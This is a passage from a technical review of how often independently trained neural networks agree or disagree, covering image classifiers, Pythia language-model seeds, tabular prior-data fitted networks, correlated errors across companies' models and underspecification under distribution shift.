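On ImageNet and iNaturalist, the disagreement rate does not match the error rate. Two ImageNet networks disagree on 15.2% of images, although each is wrong on 24.0%. The theorem implies that the votes across ImageNet runs are noticeably more one-sided than their accuracy justifies.

One possible reason for the gap of nearly nine percentage points is that the networks of Jiang and colleagues fitted their training images almost perfectly, while ImageNet networks often do not. The standard ResNet-50s of Kornblith and colleagues got 93.6% of the training images right. Another possible reason is that the official validation images differ somewhat from the training images. Kornblith and colleagues suggested this to explain why accuracy was about three percentage points higher on images held back from the training set than on the validation images, but that difference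 is too small to account for the whole gap.

Medical images are a more extreme case. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of several networks on five medical datasets. With EfficientNet-B2, a medium-sized image network, two copies disagreed on 10.6% of breast ultrasound images and had an average error of 11.5%, so the equality nearly held. On chest X-rays, two copies disagreed only 2.7% of the time, yet even the most accurate of the 50 had an error of 16.4%, so the copies were mostly making the same mistakes.

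The low disagreement on these X-rays has at least two likely causes. All the copies started from the same network, already trained on ImageNet, and differed only in the starting weights of a new last layer. They also learned from the same training labels, in which the researchers had converted uncertain diagnoses to a definite yes or no. Low disagreement on these X-rays is only weak evidence of accuracy.

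Developers can also lower disagreement deliberately. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two networks side by side, with a penalty for giving different probabilities to the same image, and kept one of them. They then measured disagreement between networks kept from separate pairs. On CIFAR-100, disagreement fell from 26.8% to 17.7%, and error fell from 26.7% to 23.4%. On iNaturalist, a version that also rewarded confident predictions lowered disagreement from 27.0% to 21.0% while error stayed at about 39%, so disagreement between separate runs can change even when the error rate barely does.

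### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two runs of a standard training procedure usually have similar accuracy. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested whether the small remaining difference shows which network is better by training a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes over the data, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 passes, the mean accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation across runs was 0.149 percentage points. The best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

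The lucky runs had almost no advantage on new images. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs averaged only 0.02 points better than the other runs. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

A simple model explains the spread. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If a run's error on one image says nothing about its errors on the others, then each image is like a separate biased coin, and the variance of the error rate on n test images is

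(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. For one pair of images, for example, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would be expected to get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the nearly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five differed by more than two percentage points from the rate expected under independence.

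Independence here is between images, not networks. Two networks still share many mistakes, because almost every network gets some images wrong and almost none gets others wrong. The result means that, after accounting for how hard each image is, no seed produces a generally better or worse network, and there are hardly any groups of images that a network gets right or wrong together.

The small excess of 0.149 over 0.145 gives an estimate of how much the networks differ in true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on unlimited images of the same kind. Jordan estimates that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points. Among 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.034 points, and it was several times larger on test sets whose images differed in kind from the training images.

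These figures also show how many predictions can change while accuracy barely changes. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets image i right is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). The predicted standard deviation of 0.145 points implies that the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over the 10,000 images is about 210, so exactly one of the two runs is right on about 420 images. Each network is right on roughly half of these, so their total scores typically differ by only about √420, or 20 images. Comparing their accuracies would therefore show a difference of only 0.2 points, even though each network correctly classifies about 200 images that the other gets wrong.

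Calibration makes it possible to estimate this spread from the error rate. In a two-class task, the average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is half the disagreement rate, which equals the error rate when the votes are calibrated. If true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of accuracy on a test set of n images is about error/(2n). For an error of 6% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.17 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and it predicted the measured spread almost perfectly.

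Networks trained from different seeds are equally good only if training is long enough and stable. After four passes through the training data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while the coin model predicted only 0.22, so the networks did differ in quality. Doubling the learning rate from its best value had a similar but much smaller effect.

The training method can also change how much accuracy varies between runs without changing the average. Removing 80% of the training images lowered mean accuracy to about 87.5%, as did removing the random changes to the images. But the variance in accuracy across runs was 3.5 times as high without the random changes as with fewer images. A large ensemble of networks trained without the random changes reached 91.2%, against 89.8% for an ensemble trained on fewer images. This larger gain from combining networks suggests that those trained without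 the random changes shared fewer mistakes.

### A change to a single weight

Summers and Dinneen reported in 2021 that changing one bit of one starting weight could produce as much disagreement as changing the random seed. Jordan repeated the test by multiplying one random weight by 1.001 before training and keeping everything else the same. After 128 passes over CIFAR-10, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images. Networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

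Changing only the first batch of images, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. When training was shorter, changing one weight led to 7.0–7.5% disagreement, compared with about 8.5% for new seeds. The later in training the change came, the less the finished networks disagreed, which fits the experiments of Kwok and colleagues.

The effects of different sources of randomness do not add up in long training. Jordan trained 4,000 networks for 64 passes with only the starting weights varying, and the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 points. With image order and random image changes also varying, it was 0.160. After four passes, the standard deviations were 0.38 and 0.45, respectively.

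Other experiments found less sensitivity. In experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, rounding differences alone caused less than half as much disagreement as new seeds. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights mattered more than the image order, although the order mattered more at higher learning rates. Jordan points out that their learning rate was below the best value. The learning rate and the length of training probably explain part of the conflict between these findings, but no experiment has varied both across all these networks.

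Because training is extremely sensitive to small changes, it is harder to attribute disagreement to any particular random choice. In Jordan's long runs, a tiny disturbance led to nearly the same amount of disagreement as a completely new start. The training method and the data appear to determine that amount, and the seed determines which images the models disagree on.

### Does a larger network disagree less?

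In theory, larger networks should agree more, because the influence of the starting weights shrinks with width and the doubling bound falls as the learning curve flattens. Measurements on image classifiers only partly support this prediction.

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli and colleagues plotted the decision regions of trained networks, meaning the areas of input space to which a network gives the same label. Each plot showed a flat slice of input space passing through three images. Repeated runs of the same architecture gave similar regions, especially for wide networks. But near the width at which a network could only just fit its training data, the regions broke into many small fragments that changed from run to run. Much narrower and much wider networks both had more reproducible regions. Most points on such a slice are unrealistic blends of photographs,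 so this test differs from counting disagreements on real images.

Accuracy seems to matter more than size alone. Jiang and colleagues varied the width, depth and other settings of their networks, and disagreement rose and fell with even small changes in test error. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of depth on CIFAR-10, using two networks from separate experiments. A ResNet-32 with 91.7% accuracy had a disagreement rate of 8.0%. A ResNet-56 trained without a penalty on large weights had 91.6% accuracy and a disagreement rate of 8.4%. With the penalty, the ResNet-56 reached 94.0% accuracy and its disagreement rate fell to 5.7%. The extra depth evidently did not lower disagreement unless accuracy also rose.

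Lockfisch and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training 50 copies each of EfficientNet-B0 (5.3 million parameters) and EfficientNet-B4 (19.5 million) on every one of their medical datasets. Their agreement score for an image is the chance that two randomly chosen copies give it the same label, rescaled so that 100 means all copies agree and 0 means the votes are split as evenly as possible. The table gives changes in percentage points. OCT scans are cross-sectional images of the retina.

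| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy, 5.3M | Accuracy, 19.5M | Change in mean agreement score | Change in share of images with full agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| OCT scans | 1,000 | 86.7% | 91.1% | +2.7 | +9.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 500 | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 | +12.8 |

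Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that a larger network reduces disagreement when it is also more accurate, and otherwise has little effect. This goes against an earlier argument that more flexible models vary more and so should disagree more. The evidence for that argument came largely from comparing linear models with deep networks, whereas both EfficientNets have far more parameters than there were training images.

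Only two datasets show a clear improvement, and one has just 156 test images, so its 4.4-point gain in accuracy amounts to about seven images. Abdominal CT is an exception to the conclusion, because accuracy rose by 0.7 points, or about 60 images, while agreement fell very slightly.

The rescaling also makes the two improvements hard to compare, because it depends on the number of classes. Without rescaling, the chance that two copies disagree fell by about 6.5 percentage points for breast ultrasound and 2.1 for OCT scans, while error fell by 4.4 points for both. Greater accuracy came with less disagreement, but not in a fixed proportion.

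A nearly unchanged average can hide changes for individual patients. On abdominal CT, the mean agreement score moved by only 0.1 points, but the score changed for 16.0% of images. The large networks disagreed on some scans that all the small networks had classified correctly.

The experiment is a limited test of the theory. The copies of each network differed only in the starting weights of the last layer, so the experiment measures how size affects the retraining of an existing network and cannot show whether large networks trained from scratch agree more than small ones. Larger EfficientNet models are also both wider and deeper, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

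The X-ray results are nevertheless what we would expect from the doubling bound. Nearly quadrupling the number of parameters did not improve accuracy, which suggests a flat learning curve, and the medium-sized copies agreed on about 97% of predictions despite their high error. Shared starting weights could also explain this agreement, and only runs that start from different weights throughout the network could show which explanation is right.

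## Measured agreement between large pretrained models

Large language models are harder to compare than image classifiers, because few organisations can afford to train one twice. Researchers have therefore compared repeated training runs of fairly small models. They have also compared the answers of large models from different companies, but those models differ in far more than the random seed.

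### Runs that converge, diverge and converge again

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five Pythia runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points in training, they calculated the KL divergence between the runs' predicted probability distributions for the same 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

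| Training steps | Divergence between runs | State of the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens get about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Predictions match overall token frequencies, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Models begin to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | Models get better at using distant context |

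The averaging argument explains the early agreement. Among predictors that ignore the context, exactly one has the lowest cross-entropy, and it assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Runs that come close to this optimum must make similar predictions, even though those predictions are poor.

The loss kept falling while the runs diverged between steps 256 and 2,000. A falling loss doesn't imply growing agreement. Suppose two runs both give the correct next token a probability of 10%, and later one gives it 60% and the other 30%. Their losses have fallen from 2.30 to 0.51 and 1.20, but the KL divergence between them has risen from zero to 0.19, counting all other tokens as one. This is consistent with the doubling bound, because models this early in training are still far from the best for their size.

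After step 2,000, the larger models converged again faster than the smaller ones. The smallest models hardly converged and finished about as far apart as they had started. The same broad pattern appeared when Fehlauer and colleagues tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and in the later training of MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words.

Agreement also depended on the token. Runs ended close together on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they began. This is possible because untrained models all give every token roughly the same probability. Agreement was strongest on tokens that the trained models predicted confidently. Among tokens to which they gave a probability below about one half, agreement varied little with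 difficulty.

One of the five runs at the largest size may have been unusual. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) left out seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model because their training loss had spiked. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, which is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size, so typical disagreement between stable runs may be lower than the average they found.

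### How much the seed matters

Kishino and colleagues compared the effect of changing the seed with the effects of other changes to a model. They calculated the log-probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 texts, then estimated the KL divergence between two models from how much the difference in their log-probabilities varied across texts. This estimate is approximate, and probably less accurate for very different models. The last four rows of the table are medians.

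| Models compared | Estimated divergence, bits per byte of text |
| --- | --- |
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Pythia 410M, different seeds | About 0.1 |
| Pythia, different sizes from 410M to 6.9B | 0.15–1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of the same model type, such as Llama 3 | 0.95 |
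| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

By this estimate, changing the seed changes a model less than fine-tuning usually does, and much less than switching to another type of model. The rows cover different sets of models, so only large differences between them are informative.

The same study measured how far a Pythia model's weights and log-probabilities moved between training steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance moved by the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. For the log-probabilities, it grew in proportion to the number of steps raised to a power of only 0.15 to 0.33, depending on the model's size. With a power of 0.2, taking ten times as many steps multiplies the squared distance by ten for the weights but only by about 1.6 for the log-probabilities. The weights are likely moving in directions that hardly affect the output. Kishino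 and colleagues suggest permutation symmetry as one reason for the difference, but it probably explains little of it, because a gradual change in the weights rarely swaps two units.

### Slow gains from size

The Pythia runs with repeated seeds are small by current standards. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) extended the comparison to two more public families with repeated seeds, DataDecide and Delphi, and to their own character-level models. They also paired similar-sized models from two generations of the Qwen family.

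The main measure of disagreement is the fall in loss from averaging the log-probabilities of several models. For two models, this equals log(1/S) from the earlier cross-entropy bound, apart from a correction for the number of models. The measure shrank roughly as N^(−γ), where N is model size and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Models ten times larger therefore disagree 17% to 37% less, and halving the disagreement requires models between 32 and nearly 6,000 times larger.

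The removable loss, the part that a better model could eliminate, fell faster than disagreement, with exponents between about 0.16 and 0.31. When loss follows a power law, the doubling bound falls at the same rate as the removable loss. If disagreement keeps falling more slowly, it must at some model size exceed the loss saved by doubling the model. Averaging two models would then give a lower loss than a single model of twice the size. The larger model could in principle reproduce the averaged pair, at least where its normalisation layers allow it, so its training must then have ended short of the best achievable loss.

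On ordinary text, most of the pairs and triples that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested had a higher loss than a single model with the same total number of parameters, so the loss saved by using the larger model was still an upper limit on their disagreement. This gap in loss generally shrank as the models grew. On specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulae and computer-checked proofs, disagreement could be several times higher, and some ensembles already had a lower loss than the larger model. Predictions of the model size at which this will happen on ordinary text depend on extrapolating both trends and on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss.

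Disagreement between the character-level models changed only slightly as training data increased from 25 to 200 bytes of text per parameter. This seems to conflict with the late convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found, but they compared models partway through training, when the learning rate was still falling. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoided such comparisons for that reason. Some of the late convergence may therefore come from smaller training steps rather than extra data.

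Disagreement between the paired Qwen models fell substantially over roughly the first 16 tokens of context, then changed little up to 32,768 tokens. As model size increased, disagreement fell more slowly on hard tokens than on easy ones, so hard tokens made up a growing share of the total disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that this is why disagreement falls so slowly overall.

They also measured the effect of a shared training history. They trained a model part of the way, then continued several copies of it on the remaining data in different orders. If the copies split after a fraction b/T of the training, they lost about

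0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

of the disagreement between fully separate runs. Splitting after 0.5% of training loses about 8%, and splitting halfway loses about 63%. This fits the finding of Kwok and colleagues that sensitivity to small changes fades early in training. Pairs that shared a late checkpoint and trained only small added sets of weights, a method called LoRA, disagreed two to four times less again.

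Evidence from training larger models with several random seeds is still scarce. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, but notes that recent comparisons at one to eight billion parameters used a single run per method. In one of its 1.3-billion-parameter settings, training succeeded with two seeds and failed with the third.

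Studies that repeat training runs often report only average scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with different starting weights and data orders averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. Their scores on a separate grammar test varied by 1.6 points. As with the image classifiers, runs with nearly equal averages may still have answered individual questions differently.

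### Networks pretrained on artificial tables

Tables of data allow a more controlled test. A prior-data fitted network trains on a very large number of artificial tables. A user then gives it a real table of labelled rows, such as patients with known diagnoses, and an unlabelled row. The network predicts the missing label without further training.

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a prior-data fitted network in each setting. Each copy had a different seed and trained on entirely separate synthetic tabular datasets from the same distribution. The table shows how often the copies predicted different labels on 30 real classification datasets, for two network designs.

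| Design | What increased | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabICLv2, 2M parameters | Training tables, from about 10,000 to the most tested | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| nanoTabPFN, 2M parameters | Training tables, from about 10,000 to the most tested | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| TabICLv2 | Parameters, from 1.5M to 9M | 7.5% | 5.9% |

Disagreement between the copies fell quickly as the number of training tables approached 10,000, then flattened, though less for nanoTabPFN, where it still fell by 45%, than for TabICLv2. Over the whole range, the extra loss due to limited training data fell 30- to 50-fold, so beyond 10,000 tables, more data mostly improved the copies without bringing them much closer together.

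Larger networks disagreed less, but the improvement was modest. Increasing the number of parameters sixfold lowered label disagreement by about a fifth and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also reflects confidence, by 41%. If the divergence followed a power law between these two sizes, the exponent would be about 0.3, a somewhat steeper decline than in the language models. The smallest increase, from 1.5 to 2 million parameters, did not change label disagreement, which stayed at 7.5%.

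Some disagreement remained in full-size TabICLv2 networks with 27.5 million parameters. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight of them in three stages. Each stage improved the individual networks, but the gain from averaging all eight stayed at about 0.8% of the log-probability score. This gain would have shrunk if the networks had been converging on the same predictions.

For simple artificial data, a long Bayesian calculation can approximate the best possible prediction. The networks came close to this reference on average, and most of their remaining error came from a few inputs. In one test with at least 1,024 labelled rows, the worst tenth of inputs accounted for over 80% of the total divergence. These inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes.

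Most of the gain from averaging separate networks also came from a small share of inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues think these are probably kinds of input that rarely appear in the artificial training data. Such inputs contribute little to the average training loss, so training does little to make separate networks agree on them. Something similar may explain why the Pythia runs' predictions diverged on rare tokens.

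### Models from different companies

Two models that are usually right must usually agree, so overall agreement between models from different companies mostly reflects their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same answer on questions that both get wrong.

The data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. On Helm, run by Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both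 wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random picking. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by picking at random.

Regressions then linked agreement on errors to the models' characteristics. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement on errors was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm. The regressions explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm.

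Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that uses the models' probabilities as well as their top answers. Observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models would reach if they gave the correct option the same average probabilities as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. The measure, called CAPA, is

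κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 ≈ 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.75, κ is about 0.28. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a negative κ means they agree less.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. κ was higher among more accurate models, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

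Some of this trend could come from models becoming more confident. Two identical models that always give 50% to each of two options have a κ of zero, because random draws from their probabilities match only half the time. If both became certain of the same answers, κ would rise even though their predictions were already identical. Confidence probably isn't the whole explanation, since Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures of similarity.

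Models with high average agreement can still make different decisions about individual people. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models ranged from one billion to 141 billion parameters and also included leading commercial systems. Their predictions were clearly similar, but the models rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions. Gorecki and Hardt conclude that the results lie between two extremes, one in which all models act as a single model and one in which equally accurate models give widely varying answers.

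### What counts as too much agreement

Random picking among wrong answers is an unrealistic baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 75% of the models that get a question wrong choose the same option, and 12.5% choose each of the other two wrong options. Two models choosing independently with these probabilities would match 59% of the time, almost the same as the 60% measured on Helm.

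Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined how much such choices of baseline matter. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of questions. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model has a 60% chance on the other half. They match on all the easy questions and on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The extra eight percentage points come entirely from the questions' difficulty.

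To account for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ_j for each model j, along with two values for each item i: d_i, which sets how easy the item is, and a_i, which sets how strongly success depends on ability. The probability that model j gets item i right is then

Φ(a_i·θ_j + d_i),

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method could also learn which wrong answers were tempting. They then checked whether the models' remaining errors were still correlated.

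On both leaderboards, accounting for difficulty removed much of the apparent excess agreement, and some correlations changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. The models may be less independent than this suggests, because a second experiment showed that the measured correlations depend on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, the remaining correlations looked like noise. As they added models from other companies, OpenAI's models began to look correlated with one another.

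The method estimates difficulty from the same answers it is used to explain. If all the models in the data share a blind spot, the method rates the affected questions as hard. Only models without the blind spot can show that the questions are answerable. Jo and colleagues found the same effect in an income-prediction task with 40 random forests, which are averages of many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated until they added other types of model.

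They also proved that any pattern of agreement can be explained by some baseline. In the extreme case, the baseline gives each model its own chance of success on each question. Setting this chance to 1 where the model was right and 0 where it was wrong reproduces the data exactly, so no excess agreement remains.

Goel and colleagues, by contrast, report that difficulty is not a major cause of the trend for more capable models to be more alike, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Their question differs from that of Jo and colleagues, who asked how much agreement remains after allowing for the difficulty of every question and the appeal of every wrong answer. If a false claim that appears throughout the training data makes a wrong answer tempting, Jo and colleagues' method attributes the resulting agreement to difficulty, not to a link between the models.

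Agreement among people is another baseline. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares agreement among models with agreement among human readers on the same scale, and also finds that agreement among models rises with capability. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. A human baseline avoids assumptions about random guessing, but the result depends on which people take part.

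Measuring D or the label disagreement rate requires no baseline. Baselines matter when researchers use agreement as evidence of a common cause.

### Why their mistakes might match

The agreement between companies' models is weak evidence for the averaging argument. Eaton and colleagues' doubling bound applies to models that are close to the best for their size on the same distribution and with the same loss. Commercial models differ in size, data and loss, and outsiders can't check how close each one is to the best for its size. After learning to predict text, most also go through post-training, which rewards helpful or correct answers and so changes the training objective.

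Overlapping training data could also explain the agreement. If a mistaken claim is common on the web, models from several companies may all learn it. This is partly compatible with the theory, which assumes a common distribution and predicts that near-minimisers will agree on its errors as well as its truths. But the data would then explain why the models give a particular wrong answer, and the averaging argument would explain only why separate runs give answers close to it.

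Models may also agree because one was trained on the outputs of another. This process, called distillation, passes on some of the original model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which excluded distillation within a company but not between companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Agreement this close suggests a shared component or a fault in the records, but the leaderboard data are not enough to determine which.

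Similar post-training could also contribute. The stronger trend among instruction-following models is consistent with this, but the effect of confidence on κ could also explain it. Many public models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and the branching experiments show how much agreement a shared training history can produce.

The tabular networks are a cleaner test because the researchers controlled how each one was trained. The copies shared no artificial training tables, did not learn from one another and had no post-training. Two copies with nine million parameters still gave the same label to about 94% of rows in real datasets. In this case, using the same training method on tables from the same distribution was enough to produce close agreement.

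## Where similar average predictions hide differences

Two networks that give the same label to 94% of inputs disagree on the other 6%, and the average does not show which inputs those are. Similarly, a small expected squared difference D means that large differences are rare on the input distribution used to compute it. The networks may still differ greatly on a particular input, and D does not measure how much they differ on inputs from other distributions.

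### What a small D permits

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. For the squared difference between two models' predictions, it gives

P(|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≥ t) ≤ D/t².

With D = 0.01 and t = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.25, or 4%. Two models reach this limit if they make identical predictions on 96% of inputs and differ by exactly 0.5 on the rest. D is also 0.01 if one model outputs 0 and the other 1 on 1% of inputs and they agree on the rest, or if they differ by 0.1 on every input.

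As with the spam filters earlier, a small difference changes a label only near the cut-off. Suppose a bank approves loans when a predicted repayment probability exceeds one half. Two models can only give different labels if the first model's prediction is within t of the cut-off or the two predictions differ by at least t. The label disagreement rate is therefore at most

(share of inputs with f₁ within t of the cut-off) + D/t².

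With D = 0.0004 and t = 0.1, the second term is 4%. If 10% of applicants have scores within 0.1 of the cut-off, up to 14% could get different decisions from the two models.

If a share q of seeds would lead to an applicant's approval, two runs disagree about that applicant with probability 2q(1 − q). An average disagreement of 5% could mean that every applicant has about a 2.6% chance of getting a different decision from the one most seeds give. It could also mean that 90% of applicants get the same decision from every seed, while the other 10% are approved by half the seeds and rejected by the rest. A bank that trained only one model would not notice that these decisions depended on the seed, because that model gives each applicant the same answer every time.

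Real models show both patterns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of 9,815 ordinary test examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526. On the remaining 28%, some runs were right and others wrong, including eight examples on which exactly half the runs were right. If the examples were patients, as in the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, the diagnosis for those 28% would depend on the seed.

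### Rare groups and new distributions

If a group makes up a share w of all inputs, it contributes w times its average squared difference to D, so that average is at most D/w. With D = 0.01, the limit is 0.05 for a group that makes up 20% of inputs, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.22. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 1, which does not restrict predictions between 0 and 1. The Pythia runs of Fehlauer and colleagues ended further apart on rare tokens than they began, which shows that models can diverge on rare inputs in practice.

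The same reasoning applies to distribution shift. If no input is more than M times as common in the new data as in the old, D on the new data is at most M times its old value. If the new data contain inputs that never occurred before, no such M exists, and the old value of D doesn't limit the new one.

In the earlier height example, a linear model that uses only centimetres and one that uses only inches make identical predictions. If a new clinic leaves the inches column at zero, the centimetres model predicts 180 for a person 180 cm tall, and the inches model predicts 0. The averaging argument still holds for the original data, but it doesn't apply to the clinic's.

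### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such models can behave very differently on data from other distributions.

One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of epidemics. Infected people pass on a disease at a rate β and stay infectious for T days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/T, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A β of 0.3 per day with T = 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with T = 2. Both settings fit the early data, but the first implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second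 about 4.5%. In their simulations, the starting value of T for gradient descent determined which forecast it produced.

They then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times, each time starting from the same weights, which had been pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives the mean accuracy across runs, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

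| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Runs that were almost equally accurate on ordinary images differed far more on some corrupted images. Accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor guide to which runs would be most accurate on the corrupted ones.

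Disagreement on individual images rose too. Two ResNet-50s gave different labels to 24.5% of ImageNet images from classes that also appear in ObjectNet, and to 50.9% of ObjectNet images. BiT's runs disagreed less, at 9.4% and 25.3% respectively, but their disagreement grew by a larger factor. Even on ObjectNet, the runs' predictions were far from independent. Two ResNet-50s agreed on 49.1% of images although each was right on only 25.9%, so they must have given the same wrong label to at least 23%.

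Medical models showed similar variation. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration for a fifth. The accuracy of ten skin-condition classifiers varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could plausibly explain the variation for all but one skin type.

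In another test, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models' ratings matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But the models differed in how strongly they linked professions to gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

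Linear models are affected as well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different representatives of groups of nearly interchangeable variants. The predictors had similar errors on the mostly British population that supplied the training data. Their errors varied far more on people from other backgrounds and correlated only weakly with their errors on the British group (correlation 0.135).

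These tests used realistic changes to the data, but searching for a model's weaknesses can reveal even larger differences between two runs. D'Amour and colleagues analysed very wide networks with random, fixed hidden weights and constructed a small shift in the inputs to increase one network's error. The shift roughly tripled that network's error but had little effect on another network with the same original error and different random weights.

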